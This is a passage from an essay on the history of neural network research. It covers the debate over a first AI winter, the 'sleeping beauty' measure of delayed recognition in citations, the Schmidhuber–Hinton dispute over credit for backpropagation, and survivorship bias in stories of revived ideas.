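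The decline in neural network research may have started before *Perceptrons* came out, though the book probably made it worse. According to Communications of the ACM, citation data show that neural network research was prominent into the early 1960s but got far fewer citations than symbolic work in the 1970s and 1980s. The field also faced a technical obstacle, which Widrow's group had run into when it tried to train two layers at once.

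Its effects, or those of the wider turn to symbolic AI, lasted a long time. By the 1980s AI textbooks had stopped discussing neural networks, and research on them continued mostly in engineering and psychology. In 1994, more than three decades after the perceptron, the head of the AI group at Manchester University described neural networks as the field's most recent success.

### Whether there was a first AI winter

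A rival explanation is that research stalled for lack of money in a "first AI winter", usually dated from 1974 to 1980. The historian Thomas Haigh disputes this in *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*, published in Communications of the ACM. Membership of the Association for Computing Machinery's main AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. Haigh thinks any American cuts hit a few elite laboratories hardest, and their members were the most likely to write memoirs. He argues in a later column for the same magazine that the real winter was the two-decade slump after the expert-systems bubble burst.

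Haigh's membership figures make it hard to describe the 1970s as a general collapse, but they measure interest rather than funding, so they don't show that money was plentiful.

The dispute matters less for neural networks than it seems, because general enthusiasm for AI is evidently a poor guide to the prospects of any one idea. Neural networks were out of favour in the 1970s, while AI as a whole was growing. Their revival began around 1986, when attendance at AI conferences peaked, and continued into the slump, when loss of faith in the older methods made room for others.

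### Measuring delayed recognition

Citation records can measure a wait without relying on anyone's memory. Researchers call a paper a sleeping beauty if it gets few citations for years and then suddenly gets many. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, draw a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its best year. They then calculate a "beauty coefficient", *B*, from how far the paper falls below that line:

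*B* = sum, over all years up to the best one, of (line − citations) ÷ (citations, or 1 if there are none)

Here is an invented paper that has its best year at age 5:

| Age in years | Citations | Line | Contribution to *B* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 3 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The total is 19, while a paper whose citations rose exactly along the line would score 0. The awakening is the year when the paper's citations are furthest from the line, which here is year 4, just before the burst.

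Ke and colleagues applied this measure to 22 million papers and found no natural boundary between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. One of the highest scores, 3,978, went to Karl Pearson's 1901 paper on what is now called principal component analysis, a standard way of simplifying data. Its citations began to rise sharply in 2002. For about 80% of the 1,000 top-scoring papers, at least three quarters of the citations came from other disciplines. An idea may therefore go unnoticed because the people who could use it read different journals. This fits the history of backpropagation, which control engineers and a student working on rounding errors developed early.

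The coefficient has weaknesses, especially for AI. *The Missing Interdiscipline*, by Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, reports that the number of machine learning papers grew more than fourfold between 2011 and 2021, so an old paper cited by the same small share of authors every year would seem to be waking up. Citations also differ from use. *Comparing scientific and technological impact of biomedical research* (2018) calculated the coefficient separately from citations in patents and in papers, and found a correlation of only 0.09 between the two. When people rediscover a method independently, late citations to the original may show only that somebody found the forgotten paper.

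Research on delayed recognition was itself slow to attract attention. According to *Forsaking your own* (2025), Eugene Garfield's 1980 paper on the subject had only ten citations by 2004.

### Who should get the credit

Schmidhuber accuses several researchers who republished backpropagation in the 1980s of failing to cite earlier work, even in later surveys. He raised this publicly when Hinton won the 2019 Honda Prize, whose organisers had credited Hinton with inventing the method. In a reply quoted in Synced's *Who Invented Backpropagation?* (2020), Hinton said he had never claimed the invention, credited the rediscovery to Rumelhart, and accepted that the group had failed to cite earlier inventors because it did not know the history. He claimed instead to have shown clearly that backpropagation could learn interesting internal representations, and that this made it popular.

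The argument started again when Hinton and Hopfield won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics (Wadhwa, 2024, *The controversy surrounding AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton’s Nobel Prize misses the point*). Hinton said the prize recognized a large community and again named Rumelhart, according to the University of Toronto's *In his words*.

Schmidhuber and Hinton agree that Hinton did not invent backpropagation. They disagree about what researchers who rediscover an idea owe to predecessors they learn of later, and about how much credit belongs to the person who shows that a method works. Schmidhuber's case is strong where the dates and methods match, as with Linnainmaa and Amari, but weaker where he gives old work a modern name. His 2025 revision calls the linear regression of Legendre and Gauss, from around 1800, the first neural network. The mathematics is the same as for a network with one linear layer,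 but Schmidhuber himself says that Rosenblatt's generation seemed unaware of it.

Other researchers objected more to Schmidhuber writing the history than to his dates. On a mailing list, one told him he was "part of history, not a historian", and Terrence Sejnowski suggested leaving the matter to historians a hundred years from now. Schmidhuber admits that the history gives prominence to his own team's work and may look like a conflict of interest, but he considers it his duty to write it. Waiting a century is a weak reply to claims that anyone can check in published papers today.

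Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog reviewed more than 40 works on the history of machine learning and found most of them biased, limited or unattractive to people in the field. Researchers who write popular histories give too much space to events they took part in and have no training in historical methods. Historians mostly write for other audiences. Literature surveys such as Schmidhuber's are usually the best guide to who published first, but they contain little about why an idea caught on or failed.

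### The ideas that never came back

Every explanation so far starts from ideas that eventually succeeded. Suppose someone lists 20 old AI papers whose ideas proved useful decades later. If they came from 200 equally promising papers, one in ten was worth reviving, but if they came from 20,000, only one in a thousand was. Readers can't tell from the list which is true. People seldom write the history of the failures, though a few are on record, such as artificial life, which faded after a burst of interest in the early 1990s.

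Most neglected papers probably stay neglected. *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences* (2015) reports that a paper's chance of becoming well cited falls rapidly the longer it goes with almost no citations. To find out how many old AI papers hold useful ideas, someone would have to choose a sample of papers without knowing what became of them and then test the ideas.

The same selection distorts explanations of the delay. Revived ideas often seem to have lacked only computing power, because the list leaves out ideas that got the computing power and still failed. It also omits ideas that caught on within a couple of years, as the transformer did, which makes the usual delay look longer than it was.

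### Long waits and sudden progress

When an idea is adopted quickly after a long wait, progress looks like a jump. Whether anyone could have predicted the jump depends on why the idea waited. If an idea needs a certain amount of computing power, and computing power grows steadily, its arrival can in principle be forecast, like the first transatlantic speed record by an aircraft. If people ignore an idea, computers keep improving in the meantime, and the first team to try it may gain several years of progress at once.

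According to Schmidhuber, researchers were training small networks on graphics processors by 2004, eight years before AlexNet. Until 2010, many believed that deep networks had to be trained without labels first. That year, his team showed on MNIST that plain backpropagation on a graphics processor was enough.

The team's image network, DanNet, then won four contests between May 2011 and September 2012, including ones for recognizing Chinese handwriting and traffic signs. AlexNet won the ImageNet contest at the end of that September. The improvement looked sudden to people who followed only ImageNet, but DanNet had started winning other contests 16 months earlier.

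These dates also limit how much potential progress could have built up while researchers neglected early ideas. Suitable processors had been available for about eight years at most, and ImageNet dates only from 2009. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) points out that progress can be fast once a method fits the hardware, because researchers concentrate on what already runs well.

Ideas may not wait as long now that a small experiment takes seconds instead of days. But many ideas only show their value in large networks, which are expensive to train. Hooker's example is capsule networks, a 2017 design meant to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on the chips that companies now build for AI, so few people will pay to find out whether they work at scale.
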